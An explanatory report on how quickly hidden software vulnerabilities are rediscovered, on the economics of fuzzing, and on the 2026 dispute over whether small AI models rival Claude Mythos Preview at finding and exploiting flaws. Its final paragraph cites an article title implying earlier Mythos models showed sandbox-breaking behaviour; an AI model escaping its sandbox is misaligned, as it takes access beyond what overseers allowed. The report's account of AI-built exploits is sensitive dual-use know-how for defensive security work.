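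If exploits expired at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13.5% expired each year, more than twice the 5.76% that Ablon and Bogart report. One likely reason for the gap is that 5.76% is a median, and the yearly figures varied so much that a few years of heavy losses could raise the average well above it. The true annual loss may therefore be closer to 13.5% than to 5.76%.

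Developers also removed some flaws without anyone finding them, by rewriting the code for other reasons. This made users of the new version safer.

The study describes only one group, BUSBY, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive. If those were its best, the study's figures may overstate how often outsiders find an elite team's most valuable flaws. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw or software that clearly predicted a long life, but they had complete dates for only about 127 exploits, too few to rule out such a pattern.

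### Why the rates differ

Estimates of the rediscovery rate differ even for one browser. Finifter and colleagues put it at 4.6% for Chrome, Atefi and colleagues at 8.63% for Chromium's stable releases, and Herr and colleagues at 10.8% for serious flaws in those releases.

Part of the difference comes from how people decide that the same flaw was found twice. Herr and colleagues counted a duplicate when an outside hunter and Google's own testing system reported the same flaw, but not when both reports came from that system. They also rejected duplicates that Google could not reproduce. Projects also judge differently whether two slightly different errors in the same piece of code are one flaw or two.

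How often people report the same flaw also depends on how quickly it is repaired. An open-source project that repairs a flaw within a week leaves little time for a second report, so a slower vendor's flaws will appear to be ones that everyone finds. The number of people looking also matters, as duplicate reports on Bugcrowd showed in 2020.

None of these differences seems large enough to explain the gap between the bug trackers and the private stock. In *Taking Stock*, people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months of the first report. RAND's 90-day rate was about a tenth of the Chrome figure. Herr and colleagues disputed such a low rate and pointed out that RAND's sample was small and secret, so nobody else could check it. They acknowledged, though, that the two studies asked different questions.

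RAND's question is the better one for judging how well a crowd protects against elite attackers. A flaw enters a bug tracker only after the crowd or the maker has found and reported it, so the tracker studies leave out flaws that only elite teams can find. They therefore probably overstate the share of flaws held by elite attackers that a crowd will find. RAND's sample would understate that share if BUSBY chose unusual targets, and its small size makes the exact rate uncertain.

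### What the rates imply for a hidden stock

The table applies each rate to an attacker who starts with 100 flaws and finds no more. It treats every rate as a constant yearly loss, which is a rough approximation because the tracker studies cover only the weeks or months before a flaw is repaired.

| Measured rate | Where it comes from | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
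| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 94 | 74 |
| 7.69% | Ozment, Microsoft | 92 | 67 |
| 8.63% | Atefi and colleagues, Chromium | 91 | 64 |
| 9.27% | Atefi and colleagues, Firefox | 91 | 61 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 87 | 51 |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, from the 6.9-year average life | 87 | 48 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 78 | 29 |

Even at the highest rate, an attacker still has more than three quarters of the stock after a year. But after five years, an attacker who loses 22% a year has less than half as many flaws left as one who loses 6%.

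The rates do not fully settle the dispute with Rescorla either. His condition for reporting a flaw amounts to S/A > (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of rediscovery, S is the damage from secret attacks, and A is the damage from attacks that follow publication. At Ozment's rate of 7.69%, S must be at least 12 times A. At 21.9% it must be about 3.6 times A, and at the 40% that RAND found over 14 years, 1.5 times. Ozment showed that p is too large to ignore, but that alone does not prove that reporting flaws reduces total damage.

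Other changes since 2004 have strengthened the case for reporting flaws. Rescorla himself wrote that automatic updates would make reporting more attractive by reducing A, and browsers and phones now install most fixes automatically. S may also be much larger than he supposed, since a private exploit can last for years. His argument still has some force for devices that seldom receive updates, because publishing a flaw in them mainly informs attackers.

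Even worthwhile repairs may never empty an attacker's stock of exploits, however, because a working team keeps adding to it. BUSBY's 207 exploits come to about 15 a year. At that pace, with an average life of 6.9 years, a team can maintain a stock of roughly 100. To keep the stock to an average of one working exploit, outsiders would have to find each flaw within about 25 days. BUSBY attacked many products, so the makers of any single one had an easier task. If it had divided its work evenly among ten products, outsiders could have taken about eight months per flaw and still kept each product to that average.

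RAND's data end in 2016, before people began using AI to look for these flaws. The surge in 2026 of reports about decade-old flaws suggests that privately held flaws may now stay secret for less time, but their average life would have to fall by about 90%, from 6.9 years, to reach eight months.

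## Fuzzing as a crowd of weak machine searchers

To find the flaws that elite attackers exploit within months instead of years, defenders would need far more searching than bounty hunters can supply. Machines can supply it through fuzzing, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes as simple in concept and easy to deploy. A fuzzer doesn't understand the program it tests, and any single input will almost certainly reveal no flaw. But one computer can often try thousands of inputs a second, so fuzzing is a good test of how far a large number of attempts can replace skill.

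### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Somebody first writes a fuzz target, a short program that passes inputs to the code under test, and usually supplies a few valid inputs to start from. The fuzzer then repeatedly picks an input from its collection, changes it at random, perhaps by flipping some bits or deleting a piece, and runs the program on the result. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it discards the input. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that developers can reproduce the failure.

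Many dangerous memory errors do not cause a crash. Testers therefore use sanitizers, tools that insert extra checks into the program (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). With a sanitizer for memory errors, the program stops as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not touch.

A fuzzer can find a flaw with far fewer guesses if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a flaw is in code that runs only if a file begins with four particular bytes. A random guess has one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, so at 1,000 inputs a second the search takes about 50 days. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, however, each correct byte makes it run a little more code, and the fuzzer keeps that input. It then needs only about 4,000 guesses, or four seconds, even if it also has to guess which byte to change. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches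 no new code, and a simple fuzzer again needs about 50 days.

### Finding Heartbleed again

A year after OpenSSL announced Heartbleed, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck tested whether a general-purpose fuzzer could have found it. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015), he ran American Fuzzy Lop, a free fuzzer by Michal Zalewski of Google, on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. The fuzzer found the flaw after about six hours on one machine.

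Setting up the search took more skill than running it. Heartbleed usually does not crash a server, so Böck had to add a memory checker. The fuzzer could only change files, but the flaw was in code that handles network messages. Böck wrote a program that made two copies of OpenSSL set up a connection with each other and could replace one of their messages with the contents of a file. He needed to know how such a connection begins and how to stop the fuzzer's memory limit from interfering with the checker.

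Böck tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed, but acknowledged that a flaw is easier to find when you know it is there. The tools had also improved since early 2014, when the fuzzer was little known and he could not get it to work with the memory checker. Zalewski wondered on a security mailing list whether the set-up had been too counterintuitive for people to try. Arnold (2015) replied in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* that the trick was clever, but he doubted it would extend far beyond the opening messages of a handful of protocols.

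More computing time would not have helped without this set-up. Böck had also fuzzed the parts of OpenSSL that read files, but fuzzing those parts could not trigger Heartbleed. He found two flaws there, but Brian Carpenter, who was fuzzing OpenSSL at the same time, had already found both.

### Trillions of inputs a day

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz open-source projects free of charge. Five months later, it was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). If it had run at that rate from the start, it would have needed about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug and nearly 6 trillion per potential vulnerability. A searcher that fails this often is useful only because each attempt takes very little computing.

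Google's public description of its fuzzing service, *OSS-Fuzz*, reports a total of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Ding and Le Goues's *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* examined 23,907 of the bugs and found that the service often finds them quickly. *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding new problems in these two image libraries within hours of each joining, even though people had already widely fuzzed and audited them.

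Fuzzing led to a similar burst of discoveries in curl. Stenberg's *5 years on OSS-Fuzz* (2022) gives the service at least partial credit for six vulnerabilities, registered in 2017 and 2018, and counts at least 36 other bugs. The fuzzing continued, but the surge of reports in 2025 and 2026 showed that it had not found all of curl's flaws.

Other projects had serious flaws after years in OSS-Fuzz. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used media framework, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of the code. The PDF library Poppler was better covered, with 16 targets that reached about 60% of its code. Many Linux systems install Poppler alongside DjVuLibre, a library for opening DjVu documents.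 OSS-Fuzz was not testing DjVuLibre, and the same researcher found a critical flaw in it.

In these cases, having too few people to decide where to aim the fuzzers was a bigger problem than having too few attempts. GitHub adds that developers may treat fuzzing as a formality and assume that Google is protecting their project, even when a build error is preventing any fuzzing. But poor coverage can't explain every missed flaw, because AISLE found some dating from the 1990s in OpenSSL, which had 139 fuzz targets.

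### The cost of one more flaw

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much adding machines would help. They used more than four years of processor time to run two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, including 263 from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. Most runs lasted six hours, and they repeated each experiment between 4 and 20 times.

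They simulated extra machines by dividing one machine's search time by the number of machines. If one machine found a flaw after eight minutes, they assumed eight machines would have found it after one minute. This is optimistic, because it assumes every machine can instantly use every other machine's discoveries.

Even so, extra machines were much better at finding the same flaws sooner than at finding new ones. In the test suite, 512 machines cut the average time to expose the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines added only about one vulnerability across all 25 programs.

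The explanation starts from the usual detection formula, in which doubling the number of inputs at first nearly doubles the chance of finding a single rare flaw. Flaws seem to vary enormously in difficulty, with about as many taking between one and two million inputs to find as between one and two billion. Each doubling therefore lets a fuzzer find about the same number of new flaws. If all the flaws were equally hard, it would find most of them at around the same time. In 1999, Brady and colleagues inferred a similar spread of difficulty for ordinary bugs.

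Suppose a program has 20 flaws. The easiest to find shows up once in a billion inputs on average, and each of the others shows up half as often as the one before it. Each machine runs a billion inputs a day.

| Machines | Expected flaws found in a day | Time to find what one machine finds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24 hours |
| 32 | 6.3 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 84 seconds |
| 32,768 | 16.3 | 2.6 seconds |

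The first 31 extra machines find about five additional flaws, the next 992 find about five more, and the next 31,744 find about another five.

Fuzzing can favour defenders because finding more flaws takes many times more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and repairs five critical flaws. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. They also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most a 15% chance of finding another. That seems too low, because if using 100 times as many machines finds five flaws, doubling the number should find about 0.75 on average. Even so, a defender who fuzzes heavily and repairs every flaw found leaves few for an attacker with the same fuzzer.

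An attacker with a better fuzzer could find many more flaws. The security researcher Cornelius Aschermann pointed out in response to the study that the difficulty of finding a flaw is not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs can reduce the computing needed to find it by orders of magnitude. One skilled person who improves the fuzzer may therefore achieve more than thousands of extra machines.

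The law is an observed pattern, and applying it to millions of machines goes far beyond the data. Böhme and Falk's results also varied between programs. On Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, coverage rose unexpectedly after a slow period, so a search that seems to have stopped may still reach new code. Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer on libxml2 for 90 days to study this change.

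In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers at once. When each kept its own collection of inputs, together they reached little more new code than 32 fuzzers that used no coverage feedback. They did far better when they shared one collection. Bug hunters competing to report a flaw first have good reason to keep partial discoveries to themselves, so human crowds may lose some of the benefit of sharing.

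### Flaws that cause no alarm

Adding more machines cannot help if the fuzzer does not detect the flaws it triggers. A program that lets an ordinary user read somebody else's files may run without a memory error for a checker to detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic used AI models to look for them instead. It found some in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

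People can sometimes write a check for a particular rule. Arithmetic errors in encryption software can produce a wrong answer without a crash, and Böck explained on the Fuzzing Project's blog how to catch them. A tester can square a number, multiply it by itself, and make the program crash if the results differ. Another method, which Böck used to find an error in OpenSSL, is to give the same calculation to two different libraries and compare the results. The fuzzer supplies the numbers, but a person has to know which answers should agree.

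Fuzzers also miss flaws that need unusual inputs or a lot of time to trigger. Running a line of code once does not test it with every value, so a fully covered function can still contain a flaw that only one value in four billion triggers. GitHub cites a flaw in libxml2 that needed an input larger than two gigabytes, but some fuzzers limit inputs to about one megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically stop each attempt after a few milliseconds. Every machine that uses the same limits will almost certainly miss such flaws.

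### Fuzz targets written by AI

AI models can do some of the work that limited OSS-Fuzz by writing fuzz targets for neglected code. In November 2024, Google credited AI-written targets with finding 26 new vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One was an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) says existing human-written targets could not have found it.

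AI-written targets also found a new vulnerability in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data. The vulnerability was in a function that a human-written target was already testing. The new target presumably used the function differently, as a new human tester might have.

Fuzzing still needs a good check for errors when AI writes the targets. *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* (Morales, September 2026) introduced a tool that uses AI to guide fuzzing. Better guidance can bring the fuzzer to new code, but the fuzzer must still detect when that code behaves incorrectly.

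### Why a reliable check matters so much

A searcher that is nearly always wrong is useful only if something else can reject its failures with little effort. At 10 trillion inputs a day, a check that raised a false alarm once in a billion runs would produce 10,000 false reports a day, more than any team of maintainers could read. A memory checker avoids this problem because it reports an error the program has actually made, along with an input that reproduces it.

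Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate near zero and contrast it with the many false reports from AI scanners. Both work for Google and have an interest in praising the service, but their claim is credible because the crashes OSS-Fuzz reports can be reproduced. The inputs that trigger those crashes also help with repairs. Since July 2026, Google has used an AI system called CodeMender to write patches for some of the flaws OSS-Fuzz finds. CodeMender tests whether each patch stops the crash without breaking anything else, and Google engineers review the patches during the trial.

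A good check can make AI reports more reliable too. In autumn 2026, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with a way to reproduce the problem and a log from a memory checker. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports no false positives among them. The project had already been fuzzed for years, so the scanner had found flaws that earlier searches missed. But it was the memory checker that made it possible for one volunteer to trust such a large batch.

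An automatic check can show that a failure is real, but not that it is new. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examined reports from April to September 2026 about V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli produced 178 vulnerability reports, of which 37 led to a fix and were not marked as duplicates. By the same standard, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities, and the overlap between the two was 25%. Bug-tracker records tend to miss flaws that both systems could have found, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the possible overlap at about 60%. Even at the higher figure, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems.

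## Small AI models against frontier models, 2025 and 2026

A small AI model, like a fuzzer, is cheap to run and often fails to find a vulnerability. Unlike a fuzzer, it can also read code and explain what seems wrong with it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, do this better but cost far more. A defender with a fixed budget can therefore buy a few runs of a frontier model or hundreds of runs of a small one.

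AI models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the test gives a model a description of each flaw and asks it to trigger a crash. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce flaws, which is easier than finding them.

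The argument over small models began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Anthropic let only selected companies and open-source developers use it.

### What Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then either submitted a report with a proof or stated that it had found nothing.

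The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and told each to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same bug. The model had already rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important, and human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

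Three of the flaws became the centre of the later dispute.

| Software | Age of flaw | What an attacker could do | Size of the search | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| FreeBSD, another free operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a file server over the internet | Hundreds of files in several hours | Not published |
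| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | Crash the program, and probably little more | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 |

The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The flaw dates from 1998, around the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, so it had survived nearly all the review since then. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg heavily, but its flaw appears only when a video frame has far more parts than any normal video has.

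Mythos Preview's exploits were a bigger advance on earlier models. In a test on known Firefox flaws that left out some of the browser's protections, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw with no human help after the first request. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. However, several thousand scans of Linux produced no working attack from outside the machine.

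Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic was withholding the details of the rest. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

### Eight small models and two old flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether much cheaper models could detect the same flaws. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, the company that had found the old flaws in OpenSSL. He gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, told them that it handled login data from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single reply, without using tools or running code.

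All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The function copies data into a space with 96 bytes left without checking that the data will fit, a mistake that resembles the one behind Heartbleed. A reader who knows this pattern can recognise it from just a few lines of code.

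The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered all of it. Kimi K2 recovered part, and Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

To find the OpenBSD flaw, a reader has to connect two errors that each look harmless. The code checks where a range of received data ends but not where it starts, which normally makes no difference. A second error makes the system write to an invalid address, but only if the same number is below one limit and above another, higher limit. A value far enough out of range can pass both tests because the numbers are counters that return to zero after their maximum. A competent reviewer who didn't notice this could reasonably decide that the condition was impossible and stop there.

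Strong searchers have a large advantage in finding flaws that take several steps to see. Suppose a strong model has a 90% chance of getting each of three steps right and a weak model has a 30% chance, independently at each step. The strong model will get all three right in 73% of its runs and the weak one in 2.7%, so an advantage of three to one at each step becomes 27 to one overall. About 48 runs of the weak model would have the same chance of finding the flaw at least once as one run of the strong model, unless the weak model can never get one of the steps right.

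Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and another open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, correctly explained why it was safe, while many larger models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, the only small model to solve the OpenBSD problem, failed this test. The exercise is well known and was probably in the models' training data, so the results are weak evidence of the models' general ability. But the changes in ranking between tests support Fort's view that ability in this field is "jagged" and that no single model is best at everything.

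### A thousand adequate detectives

Fort concluded that a defender can make up for weaker models by using them everywhere. He compared them to "a thousand adequate detectives", who can cover all the code and so turn up more flaws than a single brilliant colleague forced to pick a few places.

The comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview, which also searched OpenBSD about a thousand times and worked through a ranked list of files. Anthropic used both a highly capable model and many searches. Carlini and colleagues even begin their conclusion with Raymond's slogan that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

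Fort's argument is stronger on price. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed the newest Mythos model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. In April, Fort had listed GPT-OSS-120b at $0.04 and $0.19. If both use the same number of tokens, a defender can run the small model about 200 times for the price of one Mythos run. For a flaw that Mythos finds in half its runs, those 200 runs are at least as likely to find it if each has at least a 0.35% chance of success. That is a low threshold for the FreeBSD flaw. Repeated runs do not help with a flaw that the small model cannot detect at all, and the price comparison leaves out the cost of checking 200 sets of reports.

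The main objection to Fort's test is that he had already done most of the searching. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared the test to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Fort's prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Most of the models he retested still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it had been fixed, so their perfect score was partly due to a tendency to report flaws.

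Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone. He replied that any good scaffold, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before a model analyses the code. That is true, but his test did not show that a cheap scaffold would have narrowed the search to the right function.

### Whole files and single functions

In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the narrowing matters. It gave five models the whole file containing the OpenBSD or FreeBSD flaw, and then only the function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Three were publicly available frontier models, and Semgrep chose the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, to represent open-source models. Each model had eight tries at each task.

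The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was at least partly right.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
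| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

By this measure, 3 of 80 runs on whole files succeeded, compared with 65 of 80 on single functions. The models could usually recognise part of the flaw when given only the function that contained it, but they seldom found it in the whole file, which is itself a tiny part of an operating system.

Semgrep's own summary is harsher, stating that no model found either flaw correctly in a whole file, and none did so reliably even in the function alone. For FreeBSD, this depends on strict marking, because an answer got full marks only if it also gave details such as the exact size of the overflow. A maintainer could have repaired the flaw from a less complete report. For OpenBSD, the harsher summary is fair. Only 4 of the 40 single-function runs identified all three parts of the flaw, and one of those, by DeepSeek R1, concluded that the code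 was safe. The other 36 seem to have missed the counter that wraps around.

Eight runs are also too few to show that a model will never find a flaw. A model with a 10% chance per run would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. GPT-5.4 put the FreeBSD flaw first in a quarter of its whole-file runs, and at that rate eight runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one success. Semgrep accepts this reasoning and notes that a model that needs ten runs is still worth using if each run costs a tenth as much.

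The models also missed different flaws. When given whole files, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, though never as its first answer, and missed the OpenBSD one every time. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function every time but the FreeBSD one only once. A defender who ran both models would have had some sign of each flaw.

The same two leading public models did better in a different set-up. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, by Vidoc Security, which sells security services, Opus 4.6 reproduced both the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD one, for less than $30 per file. Both models were only partly right about the FFmpeg flaw.

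All the main parties to this dispute have something to gain from their results. Anthropic sells access to Mythos, AISLE sells a system that can use any company's models, and Semgrep sells the kind of software it recommends for choosing which code a model should read. Their figures are still useful because AISLE and Semgrep published enough for others to repeat their tests, but each company chose the test it reported.

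### Scanning a whole kernel

AISLE had already tried a search without hand-picked functions. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and which data an attacker could control. In a second request, it uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several more rounds are meant to filter out false positives. The scanner doesn't run any code. Fort adapted Raymond's slogan to "Given enough adequate minds, all zero-days are shallow."

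Fort first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Six models had three tries each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it all three times, although it had listed the right function first in only two of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. At that success rate of one in four, it would have had less than a 2% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so the scaffold probably explains the improvement. But Fort wrote the scaffold's instructions after Anthropic had published the flaw, and tuned them to memory errors of that general kind.

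The more convincing test was a ten-hour scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model. All of Fort's experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100, so the FreeBSD scan cost under a third of a cent per file.

Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own checks. Fort and his AI assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, a bug in the same subsystem as the Mythos flaw. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how severe it was. When Fort gave the file containing that error to five other models, each found it in at least two of three runs.

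This partly answers the objection by showing that a very cheap model can find real, unknown bugs in a large, well-reviewed program without being told where to look. It does not show that the model would have found what Mythos found. Fort tested for the known FreeBSD flaw only on the file that contains it, so he did not show that the flaw would have ranked among the top 40 of several hundred findings. He did not report a test on the OpenBSD flaw. When he tried nano-analyzer on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others were not detected by any of the models.

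*System Over Model, Tested*, by a trainer who teaches a course on such methods, repeated part of the work on about 50 FreeBSD files. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, failed to report the Mythos flaw on the first attempt. Gemma had hallucinated a length check that the code does not contain. But Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, and the flaw passed GPT-OSS-20b's checks in 11 of 14 further tries. Repetition recovered the flaw, as the detection formula predicts for independent attempts. False positives were the harder problem, since only one of the 30 findings in Gemma's first full report was a real defect. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 to five.

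### Choosing, recognising and exploiting

Small models have come closest to Mythos in recognising a flaw when given the relevant code. They match it on simple memory errors such as the FreeBSD one. They sometimes recognise the OpenBSD flaw, but only with hints or a small piece of code. Most of this evidence concerns memory errors, the kind nano-analyzer looks for. Fort expects nano-analyzer to miss many of AISLE's more complex logic flaws. Small models have not been similarly tested on the kind of problem reported in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026), which included protections that had silently stopped working.

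It is less clear how well small models can choose where to look. Nano-analyzer reads every file, which is sensible when each costs a fraction of a cent, but it then has to choose among its findings, and small models are bad at that. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and says that AISLE's results do not hold up when others test the models under similar conditions. That is fair for the OpenBSD flaw but too strong for the FreeBSD one, which nano-analyzer repeatedly found in a whole file.

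The gap is widest in building exploits. Fort told seven small models which protections the FreeBSD function lacked, and all of them correctly judged the flaw exploitable and sketched an attack. He then told them that the full attack was too long for the available space. Mythos had solved this problem by delivering the attack in pieces. Fort concedes that none of the small models thought of that, though several suggested other approaches, which he did not test. He thinks this step is what really distinguishes Mythos from the small models, but expects that tools and repeated attempts would narrow the gap.

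Other assessments agree that Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the improvement a "step-change", and Semgrep's *Mythos* describes exploit writing as the model's biggest advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the existing trend (plausible range three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

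The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had improved vulnerability discovery. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending.

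Defenders can repair a flaw without an exploit, which is why Fort argues that they seldom need one, but exploits also help them decide what to repair first. Carlini and colleagues write that from the code alone they might have expected FreeBSD's standard protections to block an attack. The model had to build a working exploit before they learned that the protections didn't block it. Such an exploit also proves that a reported flaw is real, which probably helps explain Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

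### From curl in May to Mythos 5.2 in November

Curl was a harder test for Mythos Preview than most programs, because other AI tools had already searched it. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for the project in May. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

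Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had the advantage of going first, because they could pick up the easier bugs. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities when he wrote about the scan, which found one. The 22 announced for October brought the total to 237, so curl published nearly fifty more within about five months of the scan. Some of the reports may already have been waiting in May, and some of the people who sent them may have used models as strong as Mythos. Even so, one pass by a frontier model had clearly not found all of curl's vulnerabilities.

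In November, Anthropic sent curl another 45 reports from its free scanning service, without naming the model that produced them. Stenberg and the other maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs.

The same service sent 372 reports to radare2. These are more impressive because radare2's maintainer, pancake, had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI security tool found early in 2026. He gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold as well as to Mythos, so this comparison can't isolate the model's effect either.

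Mozilla has searched Firefox for bugs with successive AI models. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. If Mozilla searched about equally hard each time, the newer model was finding flaws that the older one could not easily find.

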